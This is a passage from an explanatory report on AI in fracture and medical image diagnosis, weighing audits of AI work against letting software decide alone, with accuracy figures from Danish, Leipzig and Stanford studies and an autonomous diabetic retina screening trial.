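A definitive report written without the AI's result is an independent check only because a specialist can still read the X-ray alone. People may not be able to check a more capable AI's work this way. Audits also find errors only after they have happened, and can easily miss rare catastrophic ones. If an AI makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

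### Letting AI act alone

Where AI alone makes better decisions than people with AI, requiring a person to decide adds errors. In the Danish reader study, RBfracture alone was more accurate than the clinicians who used it. At the rates measured there, among 1,000 patients, 300 of them with a fracture, the software alone would miss 24 fractures and raise 84 false alarms, while clinicians using it would miss 60 and raise 105.

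Vaccaro and colleagues treat delegating a task to AI as a legitimate choice when the AI performs better alone, though they don't recommend it for fractures. Some medical AI already works this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which an autonomous system checked 900 people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Its sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% met targets set for the FDA, without a specialist checking its results at the time. In fracture care, the Vestre Viken hospitals come close to this, but a radiographer looks at each negative result before the patient goes home.

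The fracture evidence doesn't settle whether AI alone would do better in an emergency department. The Danish clinicians could not examine the patients. In the first Leipzig study, the residents knew the patients' histories and clinical findings, and they were more accurate with AI than the software was alone. The later Leipzig study used different software and residents who were treating the patients, and there the software alone was slightly more accurate.

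A hospital would therefore have to compare the AI's accuracy alone with that of its own clinicians using the AI, and repeat the comparison whenever the software or the patient population changes. If the Adelaide hip model had worked alone at Stanford with its original cut-off, a quarter of the patients with a broken hip would have gone home untreated.
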